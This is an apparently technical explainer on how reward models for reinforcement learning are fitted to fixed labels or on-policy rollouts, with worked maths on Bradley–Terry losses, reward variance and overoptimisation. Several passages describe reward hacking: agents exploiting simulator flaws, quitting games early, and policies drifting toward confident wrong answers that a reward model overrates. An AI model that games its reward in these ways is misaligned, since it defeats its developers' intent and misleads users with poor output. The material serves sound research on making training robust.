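# Learning reward models from a policy's rollouts and from fixed labels

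## What a reward model does, and three ways its training can differ

A reward model is a learned function that takes something an AI system has done, such as an answer to a question or a stretch of robot movement, and returns a number for how good it was. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the system so that it scores higher. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, reasoning models and robots on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. They can fit the reward model once, to judgements on a fixed set of examples, or keep fitting it to the system's behaviour during training. Comparing how well the two approaches work is hard because methods that learn from the system's own behaviour usually change other things as well.

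### Policies, rollouts and returns

Researchers call the system in training a policy: a rule, often a partly random one, that picks an action in each situation, or state. A rollout (or trajectory) is one complete run of the policy from the starting state to the end. The policy may collect a reward at each step, and the return is the sum of those rewards over the rollout. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as

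$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(s_h,a_h)$$

where $\tau$ is a rollout of $H$ steps, $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma=1$ the return is the plain sum. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over many rollouts.

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe how text generation fits this scheme. When a language model answers a maths problem, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. The environment only appends that token to the text. The rollout ends when the model emits a stop marker or reaches its length limit. Only the reward is missing, because the text itself doesn't show whether a line of algebra is good or bad.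 With a checker for the final answer, the last token receives the whole reward and the return equals the checker's score. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, call a learned scorer of this sort an outcome reward model (ORM). A process reward model (PRM) instead gives scores at the boundaries between reasoning steps.

The control example is Hopper, a simulated robot that Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained to do backflips in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The state is the simulator's data on the robot's body, and the action is a set of forces at its joints. The simulator had no reward for backflips, so the researchers watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one in each pair, making 900 choices in under an hour. A reward model fitted to those choices provided the reward for training. Hopper learned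 to flip, land upright and repeat.

### Why the reward has to be learned

A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of joint angles. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple substitute often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what was intended. Kaufmann and colleagues collect cases of this, including agents that exploited flaws in a simulator and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

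In maths, a program can check the answer, so the reward doesn't need a learned model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule-based reward from one reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model: plus or minus 1 for the format, then 2 for an answer that fully matches the known solution, −1.5 for a partial mismatch and −2 for an answer that is missing or unreadable. But a rule rewards only what it checks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained purely on rules of this kind, mixed languages in its output, and its developers used supervised and preference-based training in later stages to repair its language skills. There is also no answer key for tasks such as writing a summary or advising someone on how to email a professor about late homework.

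Researchers use a reward model mostly because having a person score every rollout would be too expensive. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, since the reward model scored the rest. Kaufmann and colleagues add that researchers can fit a separate reward model with ordinary supervised learning and test it on its own, while still using unlabelled rollouts to help train the policy.

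An evaluator is any learned model that judges behaviour, including those called verifiers, critics or judges. It becomes a reward model when a policy is trained to increase its numerical output. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) uses language models as evaluators and turns their judgements into a reward. The models read an answer along with questions such as "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities they give to the desired replies. An expert sets the weights by hand.

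### How a score changes the policy

Most of the methods relevant here train the policy with policy gradients. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the policy samples an answer to the maths problem and the evaluator scores it. The algorithm then computes the small change to the model's parameters that would make that answer more probable, and multiplies that change by the score. It averages the results over many sampled answers and uses the average to update the parameters, which makes high-scoring answers more common.

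Training on raw rewards makes the updates noisy, so practitioners usually subtract a baseline. Zeng and colleagues describe a leave-one-out version. Suppose the policy samples four answers to the same problem, and the one right answer gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. Each answer's score is its own reward minus the average of the other three, so the right answer scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1/3. The update then raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong ones.

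The only thing that passes from evaluator to policy in all this is a number. If the evaluator overrates confident nonsense, the policy will produce more confident nonsense. That is one reason for adding a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, training maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

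where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen reference copy, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In practice the penalty works as a tax on each sampled answer: the algorithm replaces the score $r$ with $r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so an answer that the policy now gives far more often than the reference did has to earn a higher reward to be worth it.

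Zeng and colleagues give an exact theoretical solution to this problem. The best policy's probability for each answer is the reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities add to one. Suppose the reference model gets a problem right 20% of the time, and right answers get a reward of 1 while wrong ones get 0. The best policy is then right about 93% of the time with $\beta=0.25$, about 40% with $\beta=1$, and only about 22% with $\beta=10$. An answer that the reference model never gives still has zero probability under the best policy, whatever its reward.

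If the reward model instead mistakenly gives the 1 to another answer that the reference model produces 20% of the time, the arithmetic is the same. The penalty limits how far the mistaken reward can move the policy, but it doesn't correct the mistake. If the policy moves far enough, the result can be overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

### Three separate choices

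The designer of an evaluator can make three choices separately, though people often combine them into a single question of "full trajectories versus static labels".

One difference is where the examples come from. They can form a fixed set, perhaps written by an older model, or they can be on-policy, meaning that the current policy produced them. In the standard recipe for chatbots, only the policy's training is on-policy. The policy trains on its own fresh answers at every step, while the reward model that scores them is fitted once to old answers and stays frozen unless someone refits it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates the reward model during training. Its policy is itself a judge that learns to write critiques, which the reward model scores. The critiques change as the policy trains, so a reward model fitted only to early ones may misjudge later ones.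 Each iteration therefore updates the reward model to match the policy's current critiques, then uses it to reward the policy.

Another choice is how much behaviour a single label covers. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a household robot that folds clothes. Its owner could mark single actions as correct in an app, praise the way it folded one item, or say that today's whole session went better than last week's. Broad labels take less work because, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes, people who label trajectories don't have to judge every state and action. Kaufmann and colleagues add that broad labels give the human more context but create a credit-assignment problem, since a judgement of the whole session doesn't identify which fold was bad.

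Christiano and colleagues settled on clips of one to two seconds. They found that the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. The reward model scored every step, and the researchers added up the predicted rewards over each clip. They fitted these totals to the human choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning score differences into win probabilities. A label can therefore cover a whole clip even though the reward model scores each step. Labels on full trajectories can also be static. In the usual chatbot dataset, each label compares complete answers, which are full trajectories, and the labels are collected once.

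The last choice is the training objective. Usually the reward model is trained to match the labels by predicting which of two rollouts people preferred, but it is then used to train a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this gap between how a reward is fitted and how it is used may lead to suboptimal policies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports both each reward model's accuracy on preference pairs and how much the policy trained on it improved under a separate "ground truth" reward.

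The alternative is to judge a reward model by the policy it leads to. This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) describes a leader who designs a reward and a follower who finds the best policy for it. The leader picks the reward whose best policy behaves as the leader wants. *PARL* (2023) argues that existing alignment algorithms had not accounted for the alignment objective's dependence on data generated by the policy's own trajectories. Changing the reward changes the policy, which in turn changes the rollouts used to judge the reward.

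Four families of method combine the choices differently.

| Method | Where the examples come from | What a label covers | What the fit optimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model, fitted once | A fixed set of pairs | Usually a whole answer | Agreement with the labels |
| Preference reward model, refitted | Rollouts of the current policy, added during training | A clip or a whole rollout | Agreement with the labels, old and new |
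| Inverse reinforcement learning | Fixed expert demonstrations, usually with fresh rollouts of the policy for contrast | No separate judgements; the expert's behaviour counts as good | A reward whose best policy reproduces the expert's behaviour |
| Bilevel reward learning | Often rollouts of the policy that the reward produces | Varies; often a comparison of two rollouts | An outer score that depends on the resulting policy |

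The bottom two rows overlap. Zeng and colleagues write inverse reinforcement learning as a two-level, or bilevel, problem, and *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) lists it as bilevel alongside reward design and preference-based learning. The outer score varies. In inverse reinforcement learning, it is the probability that the resulting policy gives to the expert's demonstrations. In the experiments of *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it is agreement with preferences, measured on pairs of trajectories drawn from the policy that the reward produces. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an inner loop that trains language models on individual tasks and an outer loop that tunes an addition to the reward across those tasks.

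The middle two rows are also similar. The practical algorithm that Zeng and colleagues give for inverse reinforcement learning alternates between adjusting the reward model to score the expert's answers above the policy's current ones and training the policy on the new reward. This refits the reward model on fresh rollouts, but nobody has to label them because the algorithm assumes that the expert's answer is always better.

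### Why comparisons between methods mislead

Suppose a team fits a reward model to 10,000 comparisons, trains a policy halfway, collects another 5,000 comparisons on the policy's new answers, refits the reward model, and ends with a better policy than another team that stopped at 10,000. The fresh examples may have helped, but so may having 50% more labels, which could have done just as much good on old examples. If the first team also switched to a bilevel objective, that is a third possible explanation. Separating the effect of fresh examples from the other two requires a baseline with the same number of labels and the same objective, but trained only on old examples.

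Christiano and colleagues ran something close to that. In one variant, they gathered all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout, using 700 synthetic labels on the robot tasks and 5,500 on Atari games. The variant did poorly, and the number of labels can't explain why because it was the same in both cases. But this is a harsh test of static labels. The policy is close to random at the start of training, so the fixed set contained little competent behaviour, whereas a company fitting a chatbot's reward model can begin with answers from a model that already writes well.

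In the full method, the researchers trained several reward models and asked about the clips on which the models disagreed most. Another variant from the same experiments used only one reward model, so there was no disagreement to guide the choice of clips and the researchers had to pick them at random. They also ran a variant with several reward models and randomly chosen clips, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two changes.

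Even the content of the labels can differ unintentionally. On a simulated robot called Ant, human feedback clearly outperformed synthetic labels computed from the task's true reward. The researchers attributed this to having asked the human raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

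## Fitting a reward model to a fixed set of labels

To build the fixed dataset for a chatbot's reward model, developers sample two or more answers to each prompt in a set, from the model they are about to train or from other models. People or a stronger model then mark which answer is better. The developers fit a reward model to most of these comparisons and use the rest to check how often it agrees with the labellers. They freeze the reward model before the policy starts training.

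The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a next token. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) started each reward model from the fine-tuned language model that also served as the initial policy. They fit the reward models on 80% of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with ranked answers, and kept the rest for training the policy.

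### From comparisons to scores

A comparison shows which answer won but not by how much, so the Bradley–Terry model treats each label as a partly random event. In the form that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use, the probability that answer $y_w$ beats answer $y_l$ on prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

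where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the model scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, it gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the probability would be 0.269 and the loss 1.313. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. The size of the gradient on each score is one minus the probability, which is 0.269 in the first case and 0.731 in the second. When the chosen answer scores 5 points higher, the gradient is only 0.007. Most of the learning therefore comes from comparisons that the model gets wrong or scores nearly equally.

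Adding 10 to both scores gives 12.0 and 11.0, which still differ by 1, so the probability is still 0.731 and the loss is unchanged. Any term $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt cancels in the same way. A poem that scores 12 therefore isn't necessarily better than a proof, written for a different prompt, that scores 2. This rarely matters for training a chatbot, because the leave-one-out baseline also removes $c(x)$. Doubling the original scores to 4.0 and 2.0 raises the probability to 0.881 and lowers the loss to 0.127.

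When the labels compare two robot clips of equal length, a constant added to every step's score also cancels out, but it may still affect the policy. If a run ends when the robot falls over, a positive constant rewards the robot for staying up, and a negative one rewards it for falling early.

Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. A preferred answer that scores 2.0 against 1.0 counts the same as one that scores 1.01 against 1.0. Developers also use public benchmarks. Malik and colleagues built one with 1,865 prompts. On most of them, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would get 25%. The best of the more than 100 models they tested averaged 84.1%, but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". A small part of the benchmark also measures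 the size of the gaps between scores. When the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between "red" and "green".

### Classifiers and judges

If a labeller can tell whether a single answer is right, developers can train the reward model on single answers instead of pairs. A pointwise classifier assigns a score $r$ to each answer, and $\sigma(r)$ is its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. The loss is $-\log\sigma(r)$ for a correct answer and $-\log(1-\sigma(r))$ for a wrong one. A score of 2.0 means a probability of 0.881, which gives a loss of 0.127 if the answer is correct and 2.127 if it is wrong. Unlike the pairwise loss, this loss changes when a constant is added to every score, so the labels fix the level of the scores and developers can compare them across prompts. Process reward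 models can use the same loss at each labelled step.

*RoboReward* (2026) used pointwise labels for robots. It attached the true reward from a simulator to recorded episodes and fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict that reward from a video of the whole episode. A useful reward was easier to get by predicting the robot's progress on its task than by predicting only success or failure.

A judge that writes reasons needs another kind of training, because the labels contain only verdicts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares two kinds of judge that choose between two stories. One kind outputs only the letter A or B, and the researchers trained it by supervised learning on the right letter. The other writes out its thinking first. They sampled eight of its attempts at each comparison, gave a reward of 1 to every attempt that ended with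 the right letter, and used reinforcement learning to make those attempts more likely. This raised the accuracy of a judge with 4 billion parameters from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating the written reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model raised it only to 64.7%. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate than the letter-only judges at every size tested.

### The case for fixed labels

People can inspect a fixed dataset before it affects the policy. They can read the comparisons, have a second person label a sample, remove bad labels and refit the reward model. Malik and colleagues checked every maths item in their benchmark by hand, and a developer can do the same with a training set of moderate size. If labels arrive while the policy is training, the policy may learn from a bad batch before an auditor finds it.

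The fit is also ordinary supervised learning, so another team with the same data and settings should get nearly the same model, and held-out examples show when to stop training. Raychev and colleagues could compare ten judges of different sizes and kinds because all ten learned from one set of labels. Updating a model as labels arrive is more complicated. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested four existing methods that had to retrain on all the earlier labels whenever a new one arrived, because otherwise the networks would forget what they had learned.

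The owner of a reward model can use it to train many policies and can publish it for others to use. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train language models from two families, without collecting any new human judgements. Expensive, careful labelling is easier to justify if the resulting reward model is used in dozens of training runs.

Freezing the reward model also makes the policy's progress easier to track. If the average score rises between step 100 and step 1,000, the policy's answers must have changed, because the reward model hasn't. If the reward model is also being updated, a higher score may only mean that it now scores the same answers higher.

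A policy can learn from new answers even when the labels are fixed. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using the same set of labelled pairs. The offline method trained the policy directly on the pairs, without a reward model, by raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The online method fitted a preference model to the pairs and then froze it. The policy generated two new answers at a time, the preference model labelled one as preferred, and the policy trained on that pair with the same loss as in the offline method.

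Across four summarisation and chat datasets, the online policies won more often at the same distance from the starting model, and their best results were higher. A much larger preference model judged the wins and had also supplied the labels. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the online method used more computation and an extra model, though the researchers tuned the offline method more thoroughly. They also saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and gave them to the offline method. This helped little except on one dataset, so a wider variety of answers can't explain most of the gap. Using pairs written by the finished online policy didn't close the gap either. The offline method improved when the pairs came from something close to the policy's starting point.

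### Why a better fit may not give a better policy

Tang and colleagues also found an early sign, in language models, that a policy can agree with the labels more often and still write worse answers. A policy can be used to classify a pair of answers by picking the one whose probability has risen more since training began. The offline policies picked the labelled winner 60–70% of the time. The online policies did so about 50% of the time or less, no better than guessing, yet they wrote better answers. Among the offline runs alone, classification accuracy had little relation to answer quality.

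One reason is that a policy can classify a pair correctly without making the preferred answer more likely. If the preferred answer falls from 1% to 0.5% and the rejected one from 1% to 0.1%, the policy classifies the pair correctly, but the lost probability has gone to answers nobody labelled. In these experiments, the preferred answers became less likely over time.

That result concerns policies used as classifiers. Razin and colleagues showed that a separate reward model can be perfectly accurate and still train a policy slowly. Suppose a policy usually gives four answers to a prompt. One reward model ranks them perfectly, with scores of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. Another swaps the middle two, with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.5, so it gets five of the six pairs right. The leave-one-out rule subtracts the mean score of the other three answers from each answer's score. For the best answer,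 this gives 0.02 with the perfect model and 0.93 with the flawed one, so the update that favours it is about 47 times as large with the flawed model. Rescaling the perfect model's scores may not help, because the scores of answers that the policy hardly ever gives can span the rest of its range.

Reward variance is the average squared distance of a score from the mean, taken over the answers the policy gives. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount is at least proportional to the initial variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. They also proved that, for any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long and an almost completely inaccurate one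 that works fast because it gives a high score to one excellent answer. This second proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using six reward models, and treated a stronger public reward model as the "true" reward. Five of the six were trained on different mixtures of UltraFeedback answers and answers from the initial policy. They made the sixth by compressing the range of the "true" scores without changing their order.

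| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the initial policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the initial policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from each source | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All pairs from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model did better than the true reward. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on UltraFeedback answers had a correlation of −0.51. These correlations come from only a handful of models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative sign shouldn't be taken as a general rule. The average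 of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off earlier and could start to fall. Among the four public reward models, the one with the highest variance led to the largest rise in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward didn't rise to match.

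*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by some of the same researchers, goes further and describes wrong scores that help training. Suppose the best answer should score 1, a decent one 0.8 and everything else −1. The policy starts out giving the decent answer 30% of the time and the best one 1% of the time. In the paper's simplified model, the pull towards an answer is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average, so the initial pull towards the decent answer is about 26 times as strong as the pull towards the best one. The policy comes to give the decent answer almost every time and can keep doing so for a very long time. If the reward model mistakenly scored the decent answer −1, the policy would move straight to the best one.

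They used this to design an accuracy measure that doesn't count a misranking as an error if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the trained policy better than plain accuracy did, but across 13 reward models and four language models, the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

Zhou and Biyik found a similar gap in simulated control. For each of 12 tasks, including walking robots, a robot hand and mazes, they allowed 60 comparisons between short clips from a fixed collection. They generated the labels from the task's true reward, with some randomness. Reward models fitted by five different methods assigned clearly different likelihoods to held-out comparisons. They then scored the recorded data with each reward model and trained policies on those scores, without collecting new rollouts. Averaged over the tasks, these policies performed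 about as well as each other, and as well as or slightly worse than policies trained with the true reward.

The quality of the reward model may still have mattered. If most of the recorded behaviour is from experts, this kind of training can largely copy the data regardless of the reward. Zhou and Biyik checked for that by also training policies with all rewards set to zero, which did worse on most tasks. The likelihood measure may also be part of the explanation. It penalises a model for overconfidence even when its ranking is right, and Zhou and Biyik normalised the rewards before training the policies, which would remove some of that difference.

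### How well benchmark accuracy predicts the result

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts the trained policy's performance depends heavily on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same starting model separately with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the resulting policies' performance, while accuracy on another benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60%.

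*R-Align* (2026) found similar results for judges that write reasons. On one set of comparisons, the accuracy of their verdicts correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a measure that also took account of whether the reasoning was logically consistent correlated at 0.95. But the verdict accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow makes a strong correlation hard to find. *R-Align* also proposed the second measure itself. Similarly, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own benchmark tracks policy quality much better than others do.

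*RoboReward* is the clearest case of a reward model's accuracy predicting policy success. Reward models with smaller errors on held-out episodes led to better robot policies, and the correlation was strong. But *RoboReward* measured accuracy as the mean absolute error in the predicted reward. A model that predicts nearly the same reward for good and bad episodes does poorly on that measure, even though it may still order every pair correctly.

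A reward model's usefulness also depends on how the developer uses its scores. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark correlated strongly with results from best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This method depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, and Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. For reinforcement learning, the benchmark was helpful but not sufficient for choosing a reward model. Results could drop significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, whatever the reward model's score. Razin and colleagues also found that which of their four public reward models worked best depended on the policy. A developer can reuse a frozen reward model on a new policy, but good results with an earlier policy are weak evidence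 that it will work.

Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on fixed examples than judges that gave only a letter, but usually produced lower-rated policies. Each judge was used to train policies that write stories. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and the policy trained on the pair. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes then rated the results. The letter-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. In five of the eight, the gap was larger than the estimated sampling noise.

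The two kinds of judge differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned, so the experiment can't show that reasoning was the cause. Comparing checkpoints of a single reasoning judge avoids that problem. An earlier checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Razin and colleagues' explanation doesn't directly apply, because the policy was trained only on which story won, not on scores that could be too flat.

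The ratings themselves are less reliable. The large judge was also a letter-only model from the same family, so it may have favored the same kinds of stories as the judges that came out ahead. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated letter-only policy began with the same line. A different large model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the one from the letter-only side in 42, close to an even split.

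## What goes wrong when the policy moves away from the labelled examples

Fitting a reward model keeps its average error low on the answers that people labelled. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, which starts to give answers that were rare or absent in the labelled set. This difference between the examples a model learned from and those it has to score is called distribution shift. Here the policy shifts towards answers that score highly, either because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. It therefore tends to find the answers that the reward model overrates most. A frozen verifier for maths can fail in the same way if the policy finds wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

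### A small average error in the wrong place

Suppose the labelled answers to a prompt are of three kinds.

| Kind of answer | Share of the data | True reward | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 50% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Detailed and correct | 49% | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Confident and wrong | 1% | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The mean absolute error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.49 × 0 + 0.01 × 1.3 = 0.063, which looks small when true rewards run from 0 to 1. But the policy that maximises the score always gives the confident wrong answer and earns a true reward of 0, while a policy that copied the labelled data would earn 0.99. The problem could easily go unnoticed in a held-out test, because only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs contain one right answer and one wrong one.

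With best-of-n sampling, the true reward declines gradually as n grows. The method picks the wrong answer whenever at least one of the n samples is wrong, so the expected true reward is $0.99^n$, which is 0.90 for 10 samples, 0.37 for 100 and almost zero for 1,000.

### How far the error can grow

Let $D(y)$ be the share of answer $y$ in the labelled data, $\pi(y)$ its probability under the policy, and $e(y)$ the reward model's error on it. Then

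$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\sum_y D(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)}\,|e(y)|\;\le\;\Big(\max_y\frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_{D}|e|$$

The expected error under the policy is at most the largest density ratio times the expected error under the data. In the example, the policy raises the probability of the wrong answer from 1% to 100%, so the largest ratio is 100. The expected error under the data is 0.063, so the bound is 6.3, but the actual error under the policy is 1.3. The bound is loose because it covers the case where all of the 0.063 comes from the answer whose probability rose the most, and here that answer contributed only 0.013. If the policy gives an answer that the data never contains, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless.

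A tighter bound uses the average density ratio over the policy's answers, $C$, and the mean squared error on the data, $\mathbb{E}_D[e^2]$. The expected error is at most $\sqrt{C\cdot\mathbb{E}_D[e^2]}$, which is 1.48 in the example. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantities to give a lower bound on regret, which is how much less true reward an algorithm earns than some better policy. The bound covers any algorithm that samples answers from a starting policy and sees only their probabilities and scores. For a given mean squared error, there are cases where the regret is at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C\cdot\mathbb{E}_D[e^2]}$, where $C$ now measures how rarely the starting policy gives the better policy's answers. More computation can't remove this limit, which depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the starting policy gives to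 those answers. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) makes coverage a basic condition for choosing among samples, since a scorer can pick a good answer only if one has been sampled.

### When a low test error is enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a low enough test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

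The first result assumes a data distribution that gives every possible action some probability. For any limit on regret, a small enough test error then guarantees that the policy stays within it. The case of a single prompt shows why. If every answer makes up at least a share $p$ of the data and the mean absolute error is $\varepsilon$, the errors on any two answers add up to at most $\varepsilon/p$. The policy has regret only if the reward model overrates the chosen answer or underrates the best one, so regret is also at most $\varepsilon/p$. In the three-answer example, $p$ is 0.01, so an error of 0.063 gives a bound of 6.3, which is too large to guarantee anything. To guarantee regret below 0.1, the mean error would have to be below 0.001.

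The second result starts from a fixed error tolerance. Suppose a developer accepts any reward model with a mean error of up to 0.02, and some terrible answer makes up 1% of the data. A reward model can score that answer just above the best one and add little more than 0.01 to its mean error, so the developer will accept it. Collecting a more varied dataset may not help. A chatbot can give far more than 100 terrible answers, so at least one of them must make up less than 1% of any dataset.

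Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems remain when a penalty keeps the policy near a reference policy. All of these are worst-case results. They prove that a harmful reward model can pass the test, but they do not establish how often ordinary fitting produces one.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then fitted smaller "proxy" reward models to 90% of these pairs, optimised against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

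They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold score followed two different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d=2.5$, which takes about 1,400 samples, and by $d=5$ the policy is no better than when it started. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls more slowly. Its formula can't be right very close to $d=0$, where the slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

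Larger proxies and more labels both led to higher gold scores. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues argue that random noise in the scores can't explain the decline in true reward. If the error is independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed, choosing answers with high scores still raises the true reward, but by less than it raises the score. With equal variances, the true reward rises half as fast as the score. For the true reward to fall, the relation between score and true reward has to change as the policy moves. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the labelled data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then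 writes answers past the point where extra length helps.

### What later work changed

The original curves left unclear how the number of labels affects the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving the policy further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. Labels also have sharply diminishing returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

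They derived this from a simplified model in which answers have independent, normally distributed rewards, then tested the $\sqrt{\log M}$ part with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they took the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation between proxies with clean labels and about 95–96% with noisy ones. Plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. They picked or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so the law is untested for reinforcement learning.

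*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under best-of-n the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. Besides rising and then falling, it can keep rising, fall and then rise, or keep falling, as it does in the three-answer example. A single turning point makes the best n easy to find, but the paper's method for finding it still requires labelling a sample of answers with their true rewards.

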